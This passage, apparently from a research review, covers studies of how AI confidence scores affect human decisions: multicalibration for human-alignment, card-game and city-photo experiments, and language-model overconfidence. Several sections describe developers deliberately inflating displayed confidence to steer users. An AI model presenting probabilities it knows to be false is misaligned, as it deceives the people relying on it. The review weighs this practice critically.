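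Alignment and calibration are separate properties. The AI in the example is calibrated but not aligned, and an aligned AI can be badly calibrated because alignment, like AUC, depends only on the order of the scores.

Alignment is also not enough to make an AI useful. If the AI in the example gave every patient a 0.5, it would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them benefit. It would also be perfectly aligned, since overall, patients are more likely to benefit when the doctor is more confident that they will. But she would have only her own view to go on and would get 52.5% of decisions right, compared with the 70% she can reach with the misaligned AI. Improving alignment helps only if the scores still distinguish between cases.

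### Making scores fit the user

One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 to make predictions fair to different groups. A multicalibrated model is calibrated within each of many groups at once, as well as overall. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take the groups to be the levels of the user's confidence. Perfect multicalibration then means that

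$$p(h,b)=b\quad\text{for every } h \text{ and } b.$$

Alignment follows because, if predictions with a score of $b$ come true at the rate $b$ whatever the user thinks, a higher score always means a more likely outcome. If the scores are off by at most $\alpha/2$ within each group, a higher score can go with a less likely outcome, but the two likelihoods differ by at most $\alpha$.

To multicalibrate the scores for the four kinds of patient, an engineer would adjust them according to the doctor's confidence. When confidence is low, 0.4 would become 0.65 and 0.6 would become 0.30. When it is high, 0.4 would become 0.15 and 0.6 would become 0.90. The doctor could then treat whenever the new score is above 0.5, and would get 77.5% of decisions right.

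This remedy requires the doctor to state her confidence before she sees the score, and the AI to use it. If multicalibration is perfect, her confidence adds no information beyond what the score already includes, so her best policy is to follow the score. The system now combines the two opinions, which was supposed to be her job. That may be worthwhile, but it works only if she reports her confidence honestly and keeps forming it in the same way.

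It also requires data from the people who will use the system. One method groups past cases by the user's confidence, divides each group into equal-sized bins by the AI's score, and replaces each score with the share of cases in its bin that had an outcome of 1. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove a guarantee for this method in which halving the tolerated error $\alpha$ roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, other things being equal. The number is higher still when some confidence levels are rare.

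### Four existing tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in data that Vodrahalli and colleagues collected. They used a subset of 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States, who gave their confidence before and after seeing the confidence of an AI. The participants judged which period a painting came from, whether a text was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

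Whatever people had thought at first, their confidence rose or fell with the AI's, as the assumption of monotone policies requires. Alignment was best on the cities task, which had a single violation, and worst on the incomes task, which had a maximum alignment error of 0.298. People with the AI did better than people alone on all four tasks, but better than the AI alone only on the cities task.

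That pattern fits the theory, but the results from the other tasks fit it less well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured performance by AUC, which here is how well confidence separated outcomes of 1 from outcomes of 0. On the paintings task, the maximum alignment error was only 0.058, yet people with the AI scored 82.0%, compared with 86.7% for the AI alone. On the incomes task, alignment was far worse, but people with the AI scored 79.9%, compared with 80.0% for the AI alone. Because the four tasks differ in many other ways, these results cannot show that alignment made the difference, and the researchers ask readers to treat the result with caution.

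### The card game

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people that tested the idea directly. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The computer picked one card from the pile at random, and the participant guessed its colour and gave their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. Each correct final guess won a point, worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

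The AI's confidence score took 12 values. Each value went with two piles of cards, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer. For example, a score of 54% might go with a pile containing 40 red cards and another containing 30. The average is 35 out of 65, or 54%, so the AI was perfectly calibrated by design.

Three groups had this same AI and differed only in which cards they saw. In the "towards" group, the computer tilted the selection towards the AI's score and often past it. Each black card was four times as likely to appear as each red one from the pile with 40 red cards, and the odds were reversed for the pile with 30. Participants therefore tended to see mostly black cards from the redder pile and mostly red cards from the other. At the same AI score, red was less likely when participants were more confident in it, which is the reversal behind Theorem 3. In the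 "away" group, the tilt exaggerated the real difference between the piles, and the "unbiased" group had no tilt. A fourth group, "realigned", saw cards selected as in the "towards" group, but with multicalibrated AI scores.

An earlier version of the paper, also by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), gives the values for each group:

| Group | Cards shown | AI's scores | Participants | Maximum alignment error | Measured ECE |
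|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards | Tilted towards the AI's score | Original | 102 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Away | Tilted away from it | Original | 100 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | No tilt | Original | 99 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Realigned | As in the towards group | Multicalibrated | 100 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

These groups total 401 people. The other 302 supplied the data for the multicalibration. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared 340 participants after excluding people who gave unusual answers on attention checks.

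The measure of success was how often the final guess matched the more common colour in the pile, which was the best possible guess. When a participant's first guess was wrong, the final guess was right more often in the away and unbiased groups than in the towards group, by at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the first guess was right, those two groups did worse than the towards group, by 0.01 and 0.02. The towards group had the lowest measured calibration error, so better calibration cannot explain why the others did better.

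Besides alignment, the groups differed in how people's mistakes related to the AI's. In the towards group, for the pile with 30 red cards and an AI score of 54%, the cards and the AI both pointed to red although the pile was mostly black, so the AI could not correct the mistake. In the away group, the AI was right whenever the tilt misled people. The tilt favoured red only when the pile had more red cards than the AI's score implied. If it made a mostly black pile look red, the AI's score had to be even lower than the pile's true share of red cards, and so pointed to black. In the unbiased group, people's mistakes came from chance in which cards were drawn and were unrelated to the AI's.

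Because the groups had different numbers of misleading games, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared people with the same kind of first guess. This adjusts for how often people were wrong at first, but not for which games they got wrong or whether the AI could help with them. One might therefore expect a difference of 0.15 simply because the AI shared more of people's mistakes in the towards group.

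A calculation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also counts against Theorem 3 as the explanation. For each group, they worked out the accuracy of the best monotone policy based on the participants' own confidence and the AI's. This accuracy was barely lower where alignment was worse, while the participants' actual accuracy differed more. Most of the towards group's shortfall therefore came from combining the two confidences less well than the best monotone policy would have. Participants had little chance to know better, because the instructions said that the AI saw the whole pile but might make unknown errors, and nobody told them that their own cards might be unrepresentative. The AI's score arguably carried only as much information as 13 cards, compared with their 21.

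The realigned group allows a cleaner comparison with the towards group, because both saw the same kinds of piles and cards and only the scores differed. Realignment raised the rate of right final guesses by 0.02 whether the first guess was right or wrong, though the evidence for this gain was strong after right first guesses and weak after wrong ones. The measured ECE hardly changed, so the gain probably did not come from better overall calibration. It may have been small because much of the misalignment remained. The maximum alignment error fell only from 0.20 to 0.12, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect more data or finer bins to help. However, they calculated the new scores from the true share of red cards in each pile, which is more reliable than the single outcome per case that a hospital or bank would have. Such a small gain under those conditions is modest support for realignment.

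### Whether experience would solve the problem

Theorem 3 concerns people who don't know how the two confidences interact, so its practical importance depends partly on how quickly they could find out. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a learner who makes $T$ decisions and sees the outcome after each. The learner's *regret* $R(T)$ is the total value lost compared with using the best policy from the start.

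Without alignment, the learner may have to work out the right decision separately for every pair of human and AI confidence. Let $|\mathcal{H}|$ and $|\mathcal{B}|$ be the numbers of distinct values that the two confidences can take. For any way of learning, there is some problem on which the expected regret is at least of the order

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\cdot|\mathcal{B}|\cdot T}.$$

With perfect alignment, the best policy has a simpler form. For each level of the user's confidence there is a single threshold, and the right decision is 1 when the AI's confidence is above it. One algorithm that learns these thresholds has an expected regret of at most the order

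$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\cdot T\log T}.$$

Doubling the number of different AI scores raises the first expression by about 41% and leaves the second unchanged. The card game has four levels of human confidence and 12 AI scores. A learner who can assume alignment needs four thresholds, while one who cannot faces 48 separate decisions, one for each combination of confidence level and score. Participants saw the card after each round, but in 24 rounds they could encounter at most half of those combinations.

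A doctor seeing the four kinds of patient would eventually discover the policy that is right 77.5% of the time if she kept a separate tally for each combination, but she would stay at 70% if she only adjusted her thresholds, however long she practised.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Except in the income task, algorithms that relied on thresholds had lower regret than one that treated every combination of user and AI confidence separately, even though none of the data were perfectly aligned. The threshold method needs less than full alignment. It requires that, at each level of the user's confidence, the outcome becomes no less likely as the AI's confidence rises, which was roughly true in all the data except the income task's.

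These were simulations, so they measure how hard the problem is, not how well people learn. They also assume the learner sees the outcome whatever the decision. But a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and a doctor often cannot tell whether an untreated patient would have benefited. In the example, the doctor's mistake is withholding the drug from patients who would mostly have benefited, and these are the cases where she is least likely to notice it.

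## Experiments that change the confidence score people see

In the card game, most groups saw the same AI scores but different cards. Other researchers have kept the task the same and changed the scores, which tests more directly whether model calibration helps users.

The most favourable result comes from Fregosi and colleagues' study of logic puzzles. The 184 participants each worked through 20 puzzles with five possible answers. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI's answers were scripted, and ten of the 20 were right. Its advice was still useful, because people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided.

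| | Calibrated labels (8 puzzles) | Miscalibrated labels (7 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias (AB) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias (CB) | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The remaining five puzzles had medium labels. The gap between 20 points and 2 is far too large to be chance, and was mainly due to under-reliance. Both values of AB are below 1, so people who started with the right answer usually kept it, even against confident wrong advice. But when right advice had a low-confidence label, people who started with a wrong answer were much more likely to reject it than to take it.

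The two bias ratios reveal little about calibration itself. AB counts only cases of wrong advice, which the study defines as calibrated if its confidence label is low and miscalibrated if the label is high. Comparing AB for calibrated and miscalibrated advice is therefore the same as comparing it for low and high confidence. When Fregosi and colleagues regrouped the answers by confidence, they got the same values of AB, 0.14 and 0.46, and nearly the same values of CB, 0.53 for high confidence and 5.96 for low. Both ratios therefore measure how much more readily people follow advice labelled as confident.

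### Labels that are almost never wrong

The definition also gives the calibrated labels perfect discrimination, which no real model has. In the earlier example of a thousand answers, labels like these would be high for all 810 right answers and low for all 190 wrong ones, including the 70 errors that the model scored at 90%. The 20-point gain is therefore better read as the benefit of near-perfect warnings than of calibration.

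The miscalibrated set is just as unusual, because its labels were reliably backwards. An ordinary overconfident model's scores are too high, but its right answers still tend to get higher scores than its wrong ones.

Every participant also saw a mix of both kinds of label. Medium labels aside, the confidence shown was appropriate for eight puzzles and misleading for seven, so no participant worked with a well-calibrated AI. The experiment measured how people react to single labels, but it could not measure how they react after using a calibrated system long enough to learn that its scores are dependable.

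Each puzzle had the same label for everyone, and the puzzles came in the same order, so differences between puzzles could also have affected the results. AB was 0.07 for medium labels and 0.14 for low ones, which suggests that they did. If the labels alone determined how easily wrong advice swayed people, the medium value should have fallen between those for low and high. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the fixed puzzles and order as a limitation.

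Participants rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when the confidence label was calibrated (2.21 on a four-point scale, against 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness. A simpler explanation is that people can often recognise a puzzle's solution once they see it, and that an answer they recognise as right seems more useful when it is also labelled with high confidence. The difference between high and low confidence was about five times as large (2.48 against 1.87), so usefulness ratings depended far more on the level of confidence shown than on whether it was calibrated.

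### Moving all the scores up or down

Two online experiments, with 126 people in each, came closer to changing only the AI's calibration. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final decision. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, while people working alone were right on about 65%. Its average confidence was 70% in the calibrated group, 80% in the overconfident group and 60% in the underconfident group.

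In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning which answers were right. Most failed to notice when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and assumed that its scores were accurate. Those with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more right advice. Both groups gained less accuracy from the AI than the group with the calibrated AI did. A shift of ten percentage points was enough to affect decisions, in the way one would expect if people trusted the scores as shown.

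In the second experiment, people read a statement before practising that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and during practice they received feedback on their answers and on the AI's accuracy. Most could then identify a miscalibrated AI, but their decisions did not improve. With the overconfident AI, they accepted less wrong advice than people in the first experiment, but their under-reliance rate rose from 73% to 80%, which cancelled the benefit. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 points with the underconfident one, compared with 12.5 points with the calibrated one.

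This experiment comes close to the test proposed earlier, and learning what the scores meant did not remove the harm. People extended their distrust of the scores to the answers, trusting the miscalibrated AI's predictions less than the calibrated AI's even though both were equally accurate. The warning corrected their beliefs about the scores but distorted their beliefs about the predictions, so they were still not well calibrated.

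The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have discounted the scores twice as much as they should. But this cannot explain the reaction to the underconfident AI. That warning gave people a reason to rely on the AI more, yet they still trusted its predictions less than people with the calibrated AI did. Telling users that a system has a flaw seems to lower their opinion of it even when the flaw is that its confidence scores are too low.

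### Better calibration with little visible effect

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used real models in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, and their results were much less encouraging for calibration. They trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay a loan. They then calibrated both with *isotonic regression*, which replaces each raw score with a value fitted to how often such predictions came true, without letting a higher raw score end up below a lower one.

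| | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.089 | 0.008 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| Loans | 0.064 | 0.006 | 80.5% | 80.6% |

Calibration removed about nine-tenths of the calibration error but barely changed the accuracy or the order of the scores. In the puzzle study, by contrast, the labels differed mainly in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

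In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts. They imagined planning an outdoor activity and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to cancel it. In the loan experiment, 175 people acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. Participants in both experiments learned the real outcome after each case and then rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

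Trust was about the same whether people saw calibrated or uncalibrated scores. Calibration also had no clear effect on the correlation between the predictions and people's ratings, which was slightly higher with calibrated scores for rain and slightly lower for loans.

A change in trust would have been surprising, because participants could not have detected the miscalibration from their own experience. An ECE of 0.089 means an average error of about nine percentage points. Over 20 forecasts, that changes the expected number of correct ones by fewer than two, and the actual number commonly varies that much by chance. Most people in the first city experiment likewise did not detect a shift of ten points. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which a model's confidence had little influence on trust, and its stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed had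 more influence.

The correlation is also a poor test of calibration. It measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so stretching one set evenly or adding a constant to it doesn't change the result. If a model's scores are all ten points too high and a user believes them, the user will cancel too many picnics, but the correlation between scores and cancellations can still be perfect. A nine-point correction is also less than half a step on a five-point scale, and with only 30 or 35 people per group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit.

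### How people weigh probabilities

Nizri and colleagues suspected that calibration fails to help because people don't treat probabilities at face value. They took their account of this from *prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A standard formula for the weight $w$ of a stated probability $p$ is

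$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

$\gamma$ sets how strongly people distort probabilities. At 1, they take probabilities at face value, and lower values mean more distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, which an international survey had estimated for people in the United States. For a stated 90%, the numerator is $0.9^{0.71}$, or 0.928, and the denominator is $(0.928+0.195)^{1/0.71}$, or 1.177. Dividing the two shows that a stated 90% feels like about 79%.

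The correction runs the formula backwards. To make people feel 80%, the display has to show a number that feels like 80%, which is about 91%. The formula has no simple inverse, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation:

$$w^{-1}(p)\approx\frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{1/\gamma}+(1-p)^{1/\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

| Calibrated probability | How it feels if shown as it is | Number to show, exact inverse | Number to show, approximation |
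|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| 90% | 79% | 97% | 99.8% |

The approximation is good for low probabilities but exaggerates high ones, turning a 90% chance into near-certainty. It gives more than 100% for probabilities of 91% and above, so the highest scores must have needed a cap or other adjustment before anyone saw them.

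The corrected scores did change people's behavior. In both experiments, the correlation between predictions and ratings was higher when scores were both calibrated and corrected than when they were only calibrated. Correcting the uncalibrated model's scores also raised the correlation for rain, but made almost no difference for loans. Trust ratings again stayed about the same.

### Whether a higher correlation means better decisions

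Part of the increase may come from the wider spread of the corrected scores. The correction pushes scores towards the extremes, so the distance between a 20% forecast and an 80% forecast grows from 60 points to about 77. If people's ratings include a fixed amount of random variation, a wider spread raises the correlation even when people respond to each point of probability exactly as before. Nizri and colleagues included a group who saw corrected scores with randomly chosen outcomes. The correlation in that group was significantly lower, so the wider spread cannot explain the whole increase. But people in that group could see that the predictions were worthless and had good reason to ignore them, so the comparison does not show how much of the increase came from the spread.

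A higher correlation can go with worse decisions. The loan experiment paid 10 cents for a rating of 5 if the borrower repaid and took away 10 cents if the borrower defaulted. A rating of 4 won or lost 5 cents in the same way, and a 3 paid nothing. Ratings of 2 and 1 rejected the loan, so they won money if the borrower defaulted and lost it if the borrower repaid, with 5 cents at stake for a 2 and 10 cents for a 1. The best policy is therefore to give a 5 whenever repayment is more likely than default and a 1 whenever it is less likely.

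Suppose four borrowers have calibrated repayment chances of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. An officer who rates them 1, 2, 4 and 5 has a correlation of 1 between ratings and scores and can expect to earn 20 cents. An officer who rates them 1, 1, 5 and 5 has a correlation of 0.95 and can expect to earn 24 cents. By the measure that Nizri and colleagues used, the first officer relies on the model better, despite having lower expected earnings.

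The same rules limit what the weighting correction could achieve. If people feel a stated 56% as 50%, they will wrongly reject borrowers whose repayment chance is between 50% and 56%. For all other borrowers, the distorted and true probabilities fall on the same side of the threshold, so the correction would not change a sensible officer's decision. It would matter more where the threshold is extreme, such as when a surgeon operates only if the chance of success is above 90%. Nizri and colleagues paid loan participants an average bonus of $0.31, but compared the methods only by trust and correlation. Their results support the claim that stretched scores change behaviour, but it is still unknown whether they change it for the better.

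### Deliberate exaggeration

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou measured decisions directly in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), using tasks on paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later re-analysed. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. In the first data collected, participants changed their response noticeably on only about half of the questions.

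Vodrahalli and colleagues used this data to train a model of how people respond to advice. It predicts whether a person will move the marker at all and, if so, how far. They then searched for the change to the scores that would bring the simulated people closest to the right answers. If $A$ is the log-odds of the advice (zero for a 50% score and positive when the advice favours the first of the two answers), the new score is

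$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the score doesn't change. A larger $\alpha$ makes confidence rise more steeply, and a larger $\beta$ raises the minimum confidence of all advice. With both set to 1, for example, a score of 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer and the order of the scores never change. The search selected a large $\beta$, which means advice had little effect on the simulated people unless it was fairly confident.

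New participants in the United States, 50 per task, then saw either the original or the exaggerated scores, assigned at random. Advice improved accuracy more with exaggerated scores on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy with exaggerated scores was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. For the two countries combined, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

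Exaggeration probably helped because the advice was more accurate than the people, who used it too little. Before advice, participants in the first data set were right on 64% of the paintings, while the advice was right on 90%. If the participants' mistakes were independent of the advice's, the advice was right in about 84% of disagreements, so nearly anything that made people follow it more would have helped. For sarcasm, the figures were 73% and 78%, and the advice was right in only about 57% of disagreements. Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger gains on the tasks with more accurate advice. In the terms of Guo, Wu and colleagues, exaggeration mainly reduces reliance loss, and it gives people no new information about which advice to follow.

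The original scores may also have been too cautious. The "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and averages of many people's probability judgements tend to be underconfident because individual errors pull them towards the middle. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe its ECE of 0.074 as roughly calibrated, but ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low. If they were too low, exaggerating them made them more accurate up to a point.

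### The case for and against a false number

Both adjustments show people a number that the developer knows to be wrong. The argument for this is that a score exists to help people decide, and a true number that predictably leads to bad decisions doesn't do that. If a listener always takes 91% to mean 80%, a speaker who wants to convey 80% should say 91%. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare their adjustment to a nudge, which steers people towards a better choice but leaves them free to make another.

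The comparison with a listener fits the correction for probability weighting better than it fits plain exaggeration. The correction is meant to convey the true probability to someone who distorts it. Plain exaggeration is closer to persuasion, because it raises the stated confidence by whatever amount makes people more accurate, even if they understand the original number perfectly and simply prefer their own judgement. The distinction is less clear than the weighting formula suggests, though, because prospect theory describes how probabilities count in people's choices. Someone may give 80% too little weight in a choice and still know that it means four times in five, so telling them 91% would give them a false belief about a probability they had understood correctly.

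A false number also harms people who use it as intended. Suppose an event organiser has worked out that cancelling is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 85%. The true chance is 80%, but the display shows 91%, so the organiser cancels an event that should have gone ahead. A correction fitted to the average person will similarly mislead anyone who reads probabilities more literally than average, and will introduce errors into any software that calculates with the score.

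People may also discover the exaggeration. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answers to 60 invented questions were right, and learned the result after each bet. After the first ten questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row with confidence scores of at least 70%. These participants later bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw such errors. They also judged the AI's answers less accurately (78% against 89%) and earned less per question (about 4.0 cents against 5.2). This is indirect evidence about exaggeration, because five confident errors in a row are a harsher experience than a mildly inflated score, but it suggests that the harm from being caught can last well beyond the errors themselves.

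Developers could remove the deception by telling users that they have adjusted the scores. But users might then mentally undo the adjustment or, like the people in the second city experiment, lose trust in the answers too. Secrecy is also a problem, because a company that earns more when people follow its product has a motive to exaggerate the scores beyond the point that helps users.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users and say they do not propose the method for practical use. That seems right for any number that people will read as a probability. Honest alternatives include calling advice a strong recommendation without giving a percentage, or stating the true probability as a frequency. The objection also doesn't apply to scores adjusted for human-alignment by multicalibration, because they still match how often the predicted outcome occurs.

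### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "calibrated" to mean different things. In the betting game, 70% of the answers were right. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave right answers scores spread evenly between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones scores between 20% and 55%. They call these scores calibrated, but every answer scored above 55% was right and every answer scored below 45% was wrong. The AUC works out to about 0.96 and the ECE to about 0.27, three times the ECE of the rain model that Nizri and colleagues call uncalibrated. People who saw only these scores still learned to judge 89% of the answers correctly. With feedback, users can apparently cope with badly scaled scores as long as the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

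The same confusion affects the comparison of Nizri and colleagues with Vodrahalli and colleagues. The "roughly calibrated" advice in the Vodrahalli study had a higher ECE (0.074) than the "uncalibrated" loan model in the Nizri study (0.064). These values come from very different sets of questions, so the ranking may not be reliable, but the two labels clearly do not mark a real difference in calibration.

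The results also depend on how much users would gain by always following the AI. Exaggerated confidence scores helped people date paintings, where always following the AI would have raised accuracy from 64% to 90%. Overconfident scores hurt people identifying cities, where always following it would have raised accuracy only from about 65% to 70%. With calibrated scores, people in the second city experiment gained 12.5 points, more than twice what they would have gained by always following the AI, so they must have been choosing well when to follow it. Inflated scores make people follow advice more often, which helps if they should nearly always follow it but hurts if they do better by choosing when to.

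In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people were more willing to trust predictions scored above 80% and more sceptical of those below 60%, according to Fregosi and colleagues. But Nizri and colleagues report that showing confidence was not enough to improve joint decisions, which also depended on whether people had enough knowledge the model lacked to make up for its errors.

Finally, the studies that found a benefit from exaggerated scores gave users little chance to notice the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate but never told them which answers were right, and each person answered only 32 questions. Participants therefore could not learn that advice with a 90% score was right less than 90% of the time. Someone who uses the same system every day and sees the outcomes can learn this, and the loss of trust in the betting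 game suggests that the benefit of exaggerated scores could shrink or reverse over time.

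## Experiments on how people read language-model answers

In the city and puzzle experiments, people saw a number or a label next to each answer. Chatbot users usually get only prose, and have to judge from it how likely the answer is to be right.

Researchers can measure a chatbot's confidence in an answer in several ways, and the results can differ. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the highest as the model's confidence. For other questions, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of the token "true". They can also ask the model to state a percentage. The wording of an answer also conveys confidence, through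 phrases such as "I'm certain" or "it might be". In an invented example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model's token probability for its answer is 46%, but a reader of its explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right.

### How well calibrated the models are

Language models state too much confidence in their answers on average. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were right.

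The error depended on how difficult the questions were. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science questions and reading passages, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The overall gap of nine points therefore depends on the mix of hard and easy questions.

To vary difficulty and nothing else, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model learns a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real chance follows from official US life tables. If $q_i$ is the probability that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, the chance that a guess of $g$ is within $r$ years for a person now aged $a$ is

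$$\sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} q_i\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j).$$

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2% when their real chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but by less than their accuracy did. Psychologists have long found the same *hard-easy effect* in people, and Michael and colleagues point out that any noisy estimate of accuracy will tend to produce it. An answer given with 80% confidence is therefore less likely to be right on a hard topic than on an easy one.

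Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did much better on LifeEval. Their expected calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models, and their stated confidence correlated with the real chance at 0.94, compared with 0.48. This advantage may not carry over to other questions, because a model that can work out the odds of survival from widely published tables may still be unable to tell when it has misremembered a fact.

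Part of the overconfidence comes from how developers turn a language model into a chatbot. They start with a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after this further training on MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised the average ECE of the token probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format that these models normally use raised the average ECE further, to 0.22.

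The models also reported more confidence in answers that appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's or the user's part of a conversation, then asked the model how confident it was. Average confidence was 18 points higher for the model's "own" answer when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points higher when it chose a label from "very low" to "very high". But for the larger of two Llama models, these differences were under three points.

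Presenting the answer as the user's also reduced calibration error, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend this as a simple remedy. But they tested all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Anything that made the models less confident overall would therefore have reduced the error. The remedy may help less with the answers the models would have chosen themselves, since most of those were right.

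### Confidence as commitment

A stated confidence may also reflect something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know". Kumaran computed two AUCs for the same ratings. One measured how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well they separated answers the model stood by from answers it withheld:

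$$\Delta=\text{AUC}_{\text{commitment}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, the average difference was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for token probabilities.

A positive difference is weak evidence by itself, because it could arise even if a model's stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, for example, its ratings would predict perfectly which answers it withheld but only moderately well which were right. To rule this out, Kumaran took the four models that answered without reasoning first and removed from their ratings on the verbal scale everything that the token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether a model would commit to an answer, with a median AUC of 0.64, but its median AUC for correctness was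 0.49, about chance.

This is good evidence that stated confidence partly measures the model's tendency to keep an answer, if token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence for that answer. That assumption is weaker for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over many steps. In four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two measures for reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did.

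In the models that did not reason first, stated percentages predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Weak discrimination between correct and incorrect answers is harder to fix than overconfidence, because rescaling the percentages would not change their order.

### What people infer from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge a model's confidence from its prose alone. Their main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States. Of these, 122 read the models' default explanations, and the other 179 read explanations that the researchers had altered to express more or less certainty. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions.

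| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

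When people read the models' default explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. This discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who rated it lower.

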